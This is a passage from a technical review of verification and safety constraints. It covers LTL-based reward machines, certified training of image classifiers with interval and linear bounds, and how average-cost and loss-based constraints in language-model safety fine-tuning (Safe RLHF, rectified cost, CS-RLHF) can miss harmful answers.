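*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates LTL formulas into rewards and scores a policy by its average reward per step over an infinite run. No finite stretch of the run affects this average, so it treats late failures differently than discounting does. The table shows how each measure scores "always stay parked" if the robot earns 1 per step until it rolls away and 0 afterwards.

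| First failure | LTL | Limit of 1,000 steps | Discounted, λ = 0.99 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 0 |
| Step 5 million | 0 | 1 | almost 1 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reward that depends only on the current step cannot express every formula. The paper's example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit has no effect on the average reward over an unlimited run, so a car that never visits the station gets the same average as a car that visits once and then drives on in the same way. The translation therefore uses a *reward machine*, a reward function with a small memory. The machine counts visits and gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is exactly one.

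For a general formula in an unknown environment, the machine also records every transition that has occurred so far. It uses this record to determine whether the system has reached a group of states where it can stay forever and satisfy the formula. The machine then gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the system stays in these states and follows a chosen plan. If the system abandons the plan, the rewards stop until the machine records a new transition.

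The paper proves that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the original formula, and that a policy within ε of the best average is within ε of the best probability. The translation doesn't require knowing the environment's probabilities. It assumes that there are finitely many states and that the system can fully observe them, and the machine can grow exponentially large.

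This translation keeps the meaning, but the theorem of Yang, Littman and Carbin still applies. The paper's learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, each time moving the discount factor closer to 1 and reducing the permitted error. With probability one, every policy after some round is optimal for the average reward. No one can tell in advance which round that is, because it depends on the same unknown probabilities as before. With the two parking spots, the algorithm will eventually settle on the safe one, but developers who stop training on a given day have no guarantee that it has already done so.

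## Why can looser bounds train networks that are easier to verify?

Sound bounds, unlike attacks, cannot miss a violation. Developers can use them to check a finished network or include them in the loss that trains it. Tighter bounds are better for checking, but training with the loosest bound in common use has often produced the networks that are easiest to verify.

Researchers have studied this question mainly on image classifiers. The usual specification, *local robustness*, requires the network to assign an image's correct class to every image that differs from the original by at most ε in each pixel. These images form an *ε-ball* around the original. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two steps. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the specification holds.

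### Interval bounds, linear bounds and exact search

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) computes a range for each neuron, starting from the range of each pixel. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and offsets b have ranges with centers c and radii r, its outputs have centers Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP passes a range through a ReLU by applying the ReLU to both ends. This takes little more computation than running the network and gives a sound bound on every class's score.

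The ranges do not record how neurons depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons both compute x + 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. But each neuron has the range [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives the output the range [0 − 2, 2 − 0], or [−2, 2]. Such errors multiply from layer to layer. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers widened the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100, far more than the ReLUs narrowed them.

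*Linear relaxations* keep more information by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the input. In the example, x + 1 cancels against x + 1, so the bound is exactly 0. Approximation is needed only at *unstable* ReLUs, whose input range includes both negative and positive numbers. The upper bound for such a unit is the straight line joining the ends of its graph over that range, and the lower bound is another line. CROWN, a widely used version that some researchers call DeepPoly, uses the lower line that leaves the smallest area between the two.

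When the linear bounds are inconclusive, a *complete verifier* picks an unstable ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting cases until the verifier proves them all, an attack finds a real violation, or time runs out. Because the problem is NP-complete, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

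*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better relaxations could make this search unnecessary. In experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, it computed the best bound available to any method that relaxes each nonlinear layer separately. This bound proved networks safe up to a radius only slightly larger than an existing fast method did, while attacks first succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times that radius. The true limit lies between the two, so weak attacks could explain part of the difference. But the best relaxation also did not close most of the gap to exact counts of the images on which a network was not robust. The barrier does not apply to branch and bound, or to relaxations that treat several neurons together.

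### The paradox of certified training

Another way around the barrier is to train networks for which simple bounds suffice. In *certified training*, developers compute the loss as if every wrong class had its largest possible advantage over the correct one. If this loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, and the image is certified. Requiring a loss below ln 2 is therefore a conservative surrogate. A tighter bound should make this requirement less conservative, so that more good networks meet it.

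*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) compares five bounds on four image datasets, using the same bound to train and to certify. The table gives the results for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3. The paper measures tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified share against radius. hBox uses intervals at unstable ReLUs and exact expressions elsewhere, and CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output.

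| Bound | Tightness | Certified after training (%) | Jumps as weights change | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | yes | yes |

Intervals also gave the best results in most other settings, though CROWN-IBP (R) did slightly better on one network for pictures of clothing, with 41.1 percent compared with 40.4 percent for intervals.

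On any given network, hBox certifies every image that interval bounds (IBP) certify. It would therefore certify at least 86.8 percent of images on the network that IBP training found. Training with hBox could have ended at that network, but it reached one on which hBox certifies only 83.7 percent. This shortfall is a training gap, because the surrogate allowed a better network and the optimizer did not find it.

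Jovanović and colleagues explain the gap by two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. A small example shows how CROWN loses continuity. Let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is exactly 1, and interval arithmetic finds this value. CROWN also finds it when w is zero or less. Just above zero, CROWN switches to its other lower line and the bound drops from 1 to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and its slope tells an optimizer that wants a higher bound to increase w. Reducing w by 0.1 would at once raise the bound to 1, but nothing in the gradient indicates this. (The example also shows that CROWN, though usually much tighter than intervals, is not tighter everywhere.)

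*Sensitivity* describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, an interval bound is piecewise linear. A CROWN or DeepZ bound can be a ratio of two polynomials, of degree at most about 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The five bounds differ in several ways at once, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this explanation. Jovanović and colleagues ran a better test, using variants of IBP that they had deliberately made worse. One variant widened every range by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which kept the bound continuous. Others widened it by at most that amount, so they were tighter, but the widening jumped as the weights changed. With a maximum widening of 1, the continuous variant certified 80.0 percent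 of the digits, compared with 81.8 percent for the variant with the fewest jumps and 57.0 percent for the one with the most. With a maximum of 1.5, the variant with the most jumps certified 11.3 percent, about what a network would score by always answering with the most common digit. Tighter bounds therefore help when there are few jumps, but enough jumps cancel the benefit.

The explanation has been less useful for designing better bounds. Jovanović and colleagues modified existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but each change tended to worsen another property, and none of the modified versions outperformed interval bounds.

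### Training on unsound losses

Interval training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, an interval-trained network certified 52.9 percent of images at ε = 2/255 but classified only 66.8 percent of unaltered images correctly. The loss penalizes the network for outputs it can never produce, like the −2 and 2 in the example, and the network loses useful features as training reduces that penalty.

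Müller and colleagues reduced the penalty by giving up soundness during training. Their method, SABR, first attacks the image to find a point in the ball where the loss is high. It then places a much smaller box around that point, moving it if necessary to fit inside the ball. SABR propagates intervals for this box only, so a low loss there does not guarantee a low loss in the rest of the ball. In one experiment the box was a twentieth as wide as the ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the box contained about 10⁻³⁹⁹⁷ of the ball's volume.

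After training, Müller and colleagues checked the network over the full ball with a complete verifier. SABR reached 62.8 percent certified accuracy and 79.2 percent ordinary accuracy, about 10 and 12 points higher than interval training. At ε = 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy was almost the same as interval training's (35.1 percent against 35.0), but its ordinary accuracy was higher (52.4 percent against 48.9).

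De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, obtained similar benefits from a simpler recipe, which they call MTL-IBP. The loss is

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP,

where L_adv is the loss at the worst point an attack finds, L_IBP is the interval loss, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The true worst-case loss lies between the two. A limit on L_adv alone would be permissive and a limit on L_IBP conservative, each compared with the same limit on the true worst case. The mix can err either way. If L_adv is 0.2, L_IBP is 10 and the true worst case is 0.5, the mix is about 0.3 at α = 0.01 and about 1.2 at α = 0.1.

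De Palma and colleagues found that choosing α to bring the mix closer to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give better networks. They suggest choosing α to suit the verifier that will check the network, with a larger α for a less precise verifier.

The interval term matters even when its weight is small, because without it the verifier can prove almost nothing. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained one network, the teacher, only against attacks. He then trained a second network with the same architecture to match the teacher's internal features while minimizing a mixed loss. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The verifier checked the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

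| | Teacher (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| Correct under a strong attack | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Certified | 1.2 | 64.4 |

The teacher withstood the attack more often than the student did and may be the more robust network, despite its 1.2 percent. But its robustness could almost never be proved for a given image. Measurements by Müller and colleagues suggest why the student was easier to verify. Over the full ball, interval bounds left 65.5 percent of the ReLUs unstable in a network trained against attacks, compared with 3.7 percent for SABR and 1.2 percent for interval training. Branch and bound may have to split each unstable ReLU.

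An unsound training loss is acceptable because nobody uses it as evidence that the network is safe. If it produces a poor network, the verifier will show a low certified accuracy. An unsound certificate would be far worse, since it would certify a network as safe on inputs where it fails, and no later step would correct the error. So a training surrogate should be judged by the network it produces, and a certification surrogate first by whether its guarantee is true, then by its tightness, which determines how many true guarantees the verifier can find.

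The choice of training loss still affects which checks are practical. Müller and colleagues found that interval-trained networks did about equally well under a simple interval check and a complete verifier. As they shrank SABR's training box, the share of inputs that the interval check could certify fell quickly, even though SABR trains with intervals. This makes little difference to a developer who certifies once before release, but a robot that had to check each new camera image before acting would have time for an interval check and not for a ten-minute search. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that the field should aim for networks that are easy to verify instead of relying on ever longer searches.

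### Does the paradox still hold?

The strongest challenge to the paradox comes from work that tries to fix the optimization. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) average the loss over small random changes to the weights. The averaged loss has no jumps, and its local optima are shallower. It can't be computed exactly, so they estimate it from samples. Their less compute-intensive estimator averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the network, which doubles the compute needed for training.

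The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Balauca and colleagues used a complete verifier to evaluate the networks they trained, rather than relying only on the bound each network was trained with.

| Network (parameters) | IBP | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 (281,000) | 45.4 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 53.8 |
| CNN5-L (1.25 million) | – | – | 59.3 | 56.4 |
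| CNN7 (17.2 million) | 56.0 | too costly | too costly | 63.2 |

On CNN5, CROWN beat intervals by almost eight points even without smoothing, so the simple form of the paradox does not hold there. It appeared on a smaller network, CNN3, where ordinary training gave 37.7 percent with intervals and 36.7 percent with CROWN. A more computationally demanding form of smoothing raised CROWN to 39.0 percent.

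At larger radii, interval training kept its lead on CNN3. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, ordinary interval training reached 77.2 percent, compared with 66.7 for CROWN and 74.3 for smoothed CROWN. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, smoothing reduced CROWN's result from 23.0 to 22.2 percent, while interval training reached 25.7. Jumps and sensitivity therefore do not fully explain this lead. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require heavier regularization, which loose bounds provide.

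The last row of the table shows another reason why loose bounds remain popular. Interval bounds require little enough computation to train a network with 17 million parameters, and that network, trained with MTL-IBP, beats the best smaller network trained with tight bounds. Part of the apparent optimization advantage of loose bounds therefore comes from needing less computation.

Work from 2026 still builds on interval bounds. Adding a teacher to De Palma's mixed loss raised certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 from 63.5 to 64.4 percent, averaged over six runs, but gave no clear gain at 8/255. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also combine an interval loss with a teacher, but train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities on attacked images. They write that tighter relaxations consistently train worse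 networks, but the CNN5 results contradict this. The evidence supports the more cautious claim in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) that tighter relaxations do not necessarily give better certified training.

Kaulen and colleagues cast doubt on how much the newer losses have achieved. They tuned four interval-based methods with 300 trials per method on each benchmark and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Older methods did much better than in their published results. CROWN-IBP, for example, gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, each of the four methods produced some of the best trade-offs, and the differences were modest. All four methods use intervals, so the comparison doesn't show whether a tight bound would do better with equally careful tuning.

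Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test set. Tuning on separate images instead made every method's trade-offs worse, so published certified accuracies are probably higher than the methods would achieve on new images. The individual certificates remain valid, since each is a proof about one image.

At large radii, changing the architecture may matter more than the choice of bound. Müller and colleagues cite SortNet, which by construction limits how much its output can change. It certified 40.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, five points more than SABR, but 56.9 percent at 2/255, six points fewer than SABR.

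### What a complete proof leaves out

The ε-ball stands in for the changes that developers worry about. It is practical because anyone can define it for any image without modeling weather, lenses or human behavior, and because interval arithmetic needs a starting region of this shape.

For the delivery robot's camera, most of the changes that matter lie outside the ball. Turning the camera by a single pixel can change a pixel at the edge between a black coat and a white wall by all 255 steps, while the usual specifications allow two or eight. Rain, low sun and a half-hidden pedestrian also lie far outside the ball, yet it includes noise patterns that no camera would produce. *Position* (2025) describes interval bounds and linear relaxations as certificates about norm-bounded changes, a class that leaves out most of these real-world cases. Researchers have developed separate methods for stickers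 and for rotations, but a certificate for one kind of change does not carry over to another.

Requiring the same output throughout the ball can also be too strict. Suppose the robot must stop when a person is within three meters. It should then stop at a distance reading of 2.99 meters and go at 3.01. A specification that the command stay the same within 0.05 meters would count this correct behavior as a violation. The same problem appears in images when ε is large. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn any picture into uniform gray, so no classifier could be robust on pictures of two different classes.

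Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. A network with 64 percent certified accuracy has no certificate for about one test image in three, either because the network fails on that image or because the verifier ran out of time. After release, developers can check that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball around a new image, but this does not show that the answer is right.

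The verifier can itself be wrong. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which eight teams entered tools that tried to prove properties or find violations. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organizers usually did not know the right answer in advance, so they accepted a claimed proof unless another tool produced a valid counterexample, and an error that no competitor exposed would have counted as a success. One team found such an error in Marabou, the verifier that Flinkow and colleagues used. On a set of vision transformers, an outside optimization program that Marabou relied on could report no violation where one was expected. Flinkow and colleagues did not test this type of network.

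Finally, the network that runs on the robot may not compute the same function as the network in the proof. Proofs usually treat weights and scores as exact real numbers, while computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Classifier scores are much smaller, and so are their rounding errors, but those errors can vary because different chips and software libraries add the same terms in different orders. If a verifier proves that the correct class leads by at least 0.000001 and rounding can shift the scores by 0.00001, the deployed network may still give the wrong answer.

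In a mild example from the competition, the network outputs that some tools reported with their counterexamples were sometimes missing or differed from what the organizers' standard software computed for the same input. The organizers discarded the reported outputs and used their own. This is easy to fix for a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on that input. Nobody can recheck a proof that way, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

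Developers can instead require a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, and have the verifier round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If they later compress the network to 8-bit numbers to fit on the robot's chip, this changes the function it computes, so they need to verify it again.

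## What do safety constraints in language-model fine-tuning control?

The requirement "never give a harmful answer" is not exact and does not define a region of inputs, so it cannot be verified. Developers who fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on new data) therefore limit a number that stands in for harm. In most methods, this number is a second model's score for the language model's own answers. It can also be the language model's loss on a fixed set of approved answers. The language model can still give harmful answers when either number is within its limit.

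### From harm to an average score

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the CMDP to chatbots. The method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to earn a high reward. Safe RLHF collects separate judgments of helpfulness, which train the reward model, and of harm, which train a cost model.

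Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They also say which of two answers to the same prompt is more harmful. They agreed on safety about 67 percent of the time, so the labels are already an imprecise version of the requirement.

The cost model gives each answer a score C. For a pair in which answer w is more harmful than answer l, its training loss is

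−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The others push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. These models put 96, 85 and 86 percent of test answers on the correct side of zero, and ordered about 75 percent of pairs correctly.

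Ideally, C ≤ 0 would hold for every prompt and every answer the chatbot can give. Dai and colleagues consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrain the average instead, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0. Developers choose d to control how often harmful answers occur, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

Crowdworkers labeled 53.08 percent of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, harmful before training with the method and 2.45 percent after three rounds. Because people judged the answers, the improvement is not an artifact of the cost model. However, the limit on average cost did not by itself guarantee the improvement. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

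The average score is hard to interpret because C measures the log-odds of harm, and σ(C) is the cost model's estimate of the probability. Lowering a score from −5 to −10 changes the average as much as lowering one from 5 to 0, but the first change reduces the estimated probability of harm from 0.7 percent to almost zero, while the second reduces it from 99 to 50 percent.

### Safety compensation

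When a safety constraint limits the average cost of a model's answers, very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

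Changing d does not solve this. With d = 5, the average cost must be at most −5, so this chatbot fails, but it would pass if its safe answer had a cost of −20. A limit on the average restricts the share of harmful answers only if the costs have a known minimum, as with the robot's negative costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

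Peng and colleagues tested whether safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average, using three sets of prompts for which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near and below zero. On the set with an average below zero, nearly half of the answers were unsafe, and training with a limit on the average cost made the model no safer. Toward the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe.

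They propose replacing the cost with max(C, 0), which counts every safe answer as zero. The two answers above then average 2.5, and no safe answer can offset the unsafe one. Their algorithm trains on helpfulness alone when an answer is safe and adds a penalty for harm when it is not. The table compares it with Safe RLHF. "Helpfulness" is the change in average reward from the initial model.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model (%) | Safe according to GPT-4o (%) | Helpfulness |
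|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, initial | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified cost | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, initial | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rectified cost | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost seven points below the limit of zero, yet 23 percent of its answers had a positive cost. The scores in the table come from the same cost model that was used in training, so GPT-4o's verdicts are the better test. The rectified cost also does better by those verdicts. GPT-4o's figures are much lower than the cost model's, but GPT-4o judged mostly different prompts, so the difference does not measure the cost model's error.

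Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rectified cost, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. For Llama, Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, but used a learning rate two and a half times higher for the rectified cost.

### Why a finite penalty is not enough

Because max(C, 0) is never negative, requiring its average to be zero is equivalent to the ideal constraint, as measured by the cost model. Peng and colleagues prove that a penalty on the rectified cost gives the same solution, but only if the penalty's weight can grow without limit. In practice, they cap the weight at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama.

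With a capped weight, a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh the harm. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 0.1 and earns 2 points more reward than the best safe answer. A weight of 15 subtracts only 1.5 points, so training favors the harmful answer. (The algorithm also rescales rewards and costs, which moves the break-even point but does not remove it.)

A small average of max(C, 0) does not limit the share of unsafe answers. If every answer has a cost of 0.1, the average is 0.1, but all answers are unsafe. Unlike the ramps discussed earlier, max(C, 0) does not majorize the violation count, because it is below 1 for costs between 0 and 1.

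An ordinary language model also cannot comply exactly, because when it samples from its full distribution, every possible text has some probability, including harmful ones. The rectified average is therefore always slightly above zero, and the penalty weight, which never decreases, would keep growing without a cap. Robots trained with a cost limit of zero had the same problem.

### Limiting damage to approved answers

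Entesari and Fazlyab instead study how to keep a model safe when someone fine-tunes it for a new task. Their constraint limits how often, across 5,000 approved answers, the model's loss exceeds a reference model's by more than 0.1. It does not score answers the model itself generates.

Each training step works as follows.

1. The algorithm draws ten task examples and ten safe examples.
2. It computes the direction that lowers the task loss fastest, −∇L.
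3. For each safe example it computes the rise in loss since the start of fine-tuning. It then converts the rises into ramp values, averages them and subtracts the allowed 0.05. The result is g, and the constraint is g ≤ 0.
4. If a step along −∇L would keep g at or below zero, the algorithm takes that step. Otherwise it subtracts λ∇g, the smallest correction that would do so.

The algorithm judges the effect of a step from the gradient of g. For a step size η, the required weight is

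λ = (g/η − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖².

This weight resembles a Lagrange multiplier, but the algorithm computes it from scratch at each step, so it doesn't need time to build up. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

In a batch of ten, one violation brings the average ramp value to at least 0.1, twice the 5 percent limit, so each step effectively allows no violations in its batch. This makes the constraint stricter than the specification, but errors from sampling and from the gradient approximation can still let violations through.

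Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models and three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They first trained each model on the safe examples to obtain the reference model. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful prompts with harmful answers. A moderation model judged the answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers classed as harmful in the SST-2 experiments.

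| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 43.4 | 55.3 |
| Reference model | 35.0 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| After plain fine-tuning | 54.6 | 67.0 | 91.0 |
| Best of seven other defenses | 36.3 | 52.9 | 79.4 |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | 34.0 | 53.9 | 77.6 |

The method kept all three models close to their references, even when the harmful share of the data varied. On Qwen-3.5-4B, raising that share from 5 to 50 percent increased harmful answers from 31.1 to 34.0 percent with the method and from 42.5 to 54.6 percent with plain fine-tuning. The best of the other defenses did about as well on SST-2, but no single defense was best on every model.

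The trade-off between accuracy and safety was harder on the mathematics task. On Qwen-3.5-4B, plain fine-tuning reached 63.3 percent accuracy with 63.7 percent harmful answers, while the constrained model had 26.7 percent accuracy and 36.0 percent harmful answers. Two other defenses gave slightly fewer harmful answers but were only about 14 percent accurate, which Entesari and Fazlyab describe as degradation rather than safety. The constrained model was more accurate than those two and the reference (17.0 percent), but no more accurate than the original model (28.0 percent).

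### Why low loss on safe answers is not safety

The constraint preserves the reference model's behavior, including its harmful answers. Llama's reference model gave harmful answers to 78.6 percent of the prompts, so a fine-tuned model with a similar rate counts as a success. For Llama and Qwen-3.5-9B, the defended model was more harmful than the publicly available original.

The preliminary training on safe examples raised Llama's share of harmful answers from 55.3 to 78.6 percent, even though that training minimizes the loss on approved answers. Entesari and Fazlyab don't explain the increase, but they cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on benign data made models less safe. The new examples may similarly have partly weakened the original models' tendency to refuse.

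A model's behavior can change even if its loss on an approved answer stays the same. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens (words or word fragments) long and has an average loss of 1 per token. The model's probability of writing exactly that answer is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A rise of 0.1 in the loss on the whole answer lowers this probability by about 10 percent. Almost all of the probability is on other texts, and it can shift from refusals to harmful answers without changing the loss on the approved one.

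Starting from a safer reference model did not help on SST-2. Another defense, Antibody, had reduced Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful answers to 20.4 percent. That rate rose to 37.8 percent after constrained fine-tuning, compared with 34.0 percent when starting from the less safe reference. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the loss on safe examples does not fully capture the added safety, but note that they had not readjusted the constraint's settings for the new reference.

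The explanation could be the surrogate gap or the training gap. In the first case, the final model met the constraint, but the constraint failed to measure what mattered. In the second, noisy batches let the model break the constraint, and a larger batch might help. The published tables can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they report scores only for generated answers and not how many safe examples had a rise above 0.1.

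Varying the settings gives some evidence of the surrogate gap. Entesari and Fazlyab varied the allowed violation rate from 1 to 20 percent, and the harmful share stayed between 30.0 and 32.0 percent with no clear trend. The share was still 30.3 percent when they reduced the slope of the ramp from 10 to 1. At that slope, the ramp has a value of 0.9 for an answer with no damage, so even the reference model breaks the constraint by a wide margin. They interpret this stability as robustness, but it also means the allowed violation rate had no visible effect on how often the model gave harmful answers.

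### Other properties to constrain

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) change both the cost model and the penalty. CS-RLHF uses a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and answers with yes-or-no safety labels. Its cost is an estimated probability between 0 and 1, so a very safe answer cannot earn unlimited credit. The penalty is λ · max(E[c] − d, 0), where c is the cost, d is the limit and λ is a fixed weight. Peng and colleagues apply the maximum before averaging, but CS-RLHF applies it after, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones, although each can contribute at most d.

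Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit on average cost by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of a reward. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be, λ must be at least 2R/ε. They say that a Lagrangian method cannot offer such a guarantee, but an ordinary penalty λ(E[c] − d) with λ fixed at the same value gives the same bound on cost. Using the maximum adds a guarantee that the best policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, because reducing cost below d brings no further benefit.

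Choosing the weight still takes trial and error. A weight of 30 brought all answers into the safe region but made them much less helpful. Weights that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) in the unsafe region.

CS-RLHF's advantage over Safe RLHF looks larger when measured by CS-RLHF's own cost model than when judged by people, though the two tests used different prompts. The cost model classified 106 of CS-RLHF's answers to 120 new jailbreaks as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. People who compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts found CS-RLHF's less harmful in 58 percent of cases and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 39 percent.

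Pandit and colleagues also argue that ranking pairs can push a safe answer's cost above zero, because the cost model has to give it a higher cost than an even safer answer. Their worked example holds the safer answer's cost fixed at −0.9. If training can lower both costs, it can keep them in the right order and below zero.

Pandit and colleagues tested 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 of them, while a new cost model accepted 786, and human experts confirmed that 714 of those 786 were safe. Yet Peng and colleagues found that a Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.6 percent of a Safe RLHF model's answers. Pandit and colleagues used their own prompts, which included jailbreaks, but the difference is so large that it may also come from how each group applied the cutoff. Either way, the same limit on a cost model's scores can mean very different things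 on different prompts.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. They start from *first-order stochastic dominance*, which requires that when the new model's answers and a reference model's answers are each sorted by cost, the new model's cost is no higher at any position. A model could not meet this condition by making its safe answers safer and its worst answers worse.

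Their training method, RAD, uses a looser condition. It adds up the improvements at the positions where the new model is better and requires a total of at least κ. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this sum does not certify dominance. Suppose the reference model's two answers both have a cost of 0, and the new model's have costs of −10 and +5. With each answer weighted by one half, the improvements total 5, so the new model passes for any κ up to 5, although its worst answer has become harmful. RAD's sum ignores the +5, whereas the average limit counts it against the −10. Adding up how much worse the new model is at the positions where it is worse, and requiring that total to be zero, would express dominance exactly.

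RAD can give more weight to the highest costs. In experiments, its answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on an unfamiliar set of prompts, and remained competitive in helpfulness. Training may produce a better model than the constraint requires.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and select from its answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which samples several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost. Raising λ lowers the average cost, so developers can find the right value with a quick search on a small set of prompts. The constraint is still a limit on average cost, and LARA can only choose among the answers the model generates. LARA's λ is only a heuristic for methods that steer a model one token at a time.

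On two 3-billion-parameter models, LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. Ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which served as a judge, barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the judge does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness, citing a correlation of 0.73 between its ratings of the two, compared with 0.13 between the reward and cost models' scores. They recommend using the reward and cost models instead. But the judge's ratings would also stay flat if selecting for low cost scores did not make the answers safer.

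The table applies each constraint to a model whose two answers have cost scores of −10 and +5. It converts these scores into probabilities of harm for CS-RLHF.

| Method | What the constraint limits | Result for −10 and +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF and LARA | Average cost of the answers | −2.5, passes a limit of 0 |
| Rectified policy optimization | Average of the positive costs only | 2.5, fails a limit of 0 |
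| CS-RLHF | Average estimated probability of harm | 0.497, passes if d = 0.5 |
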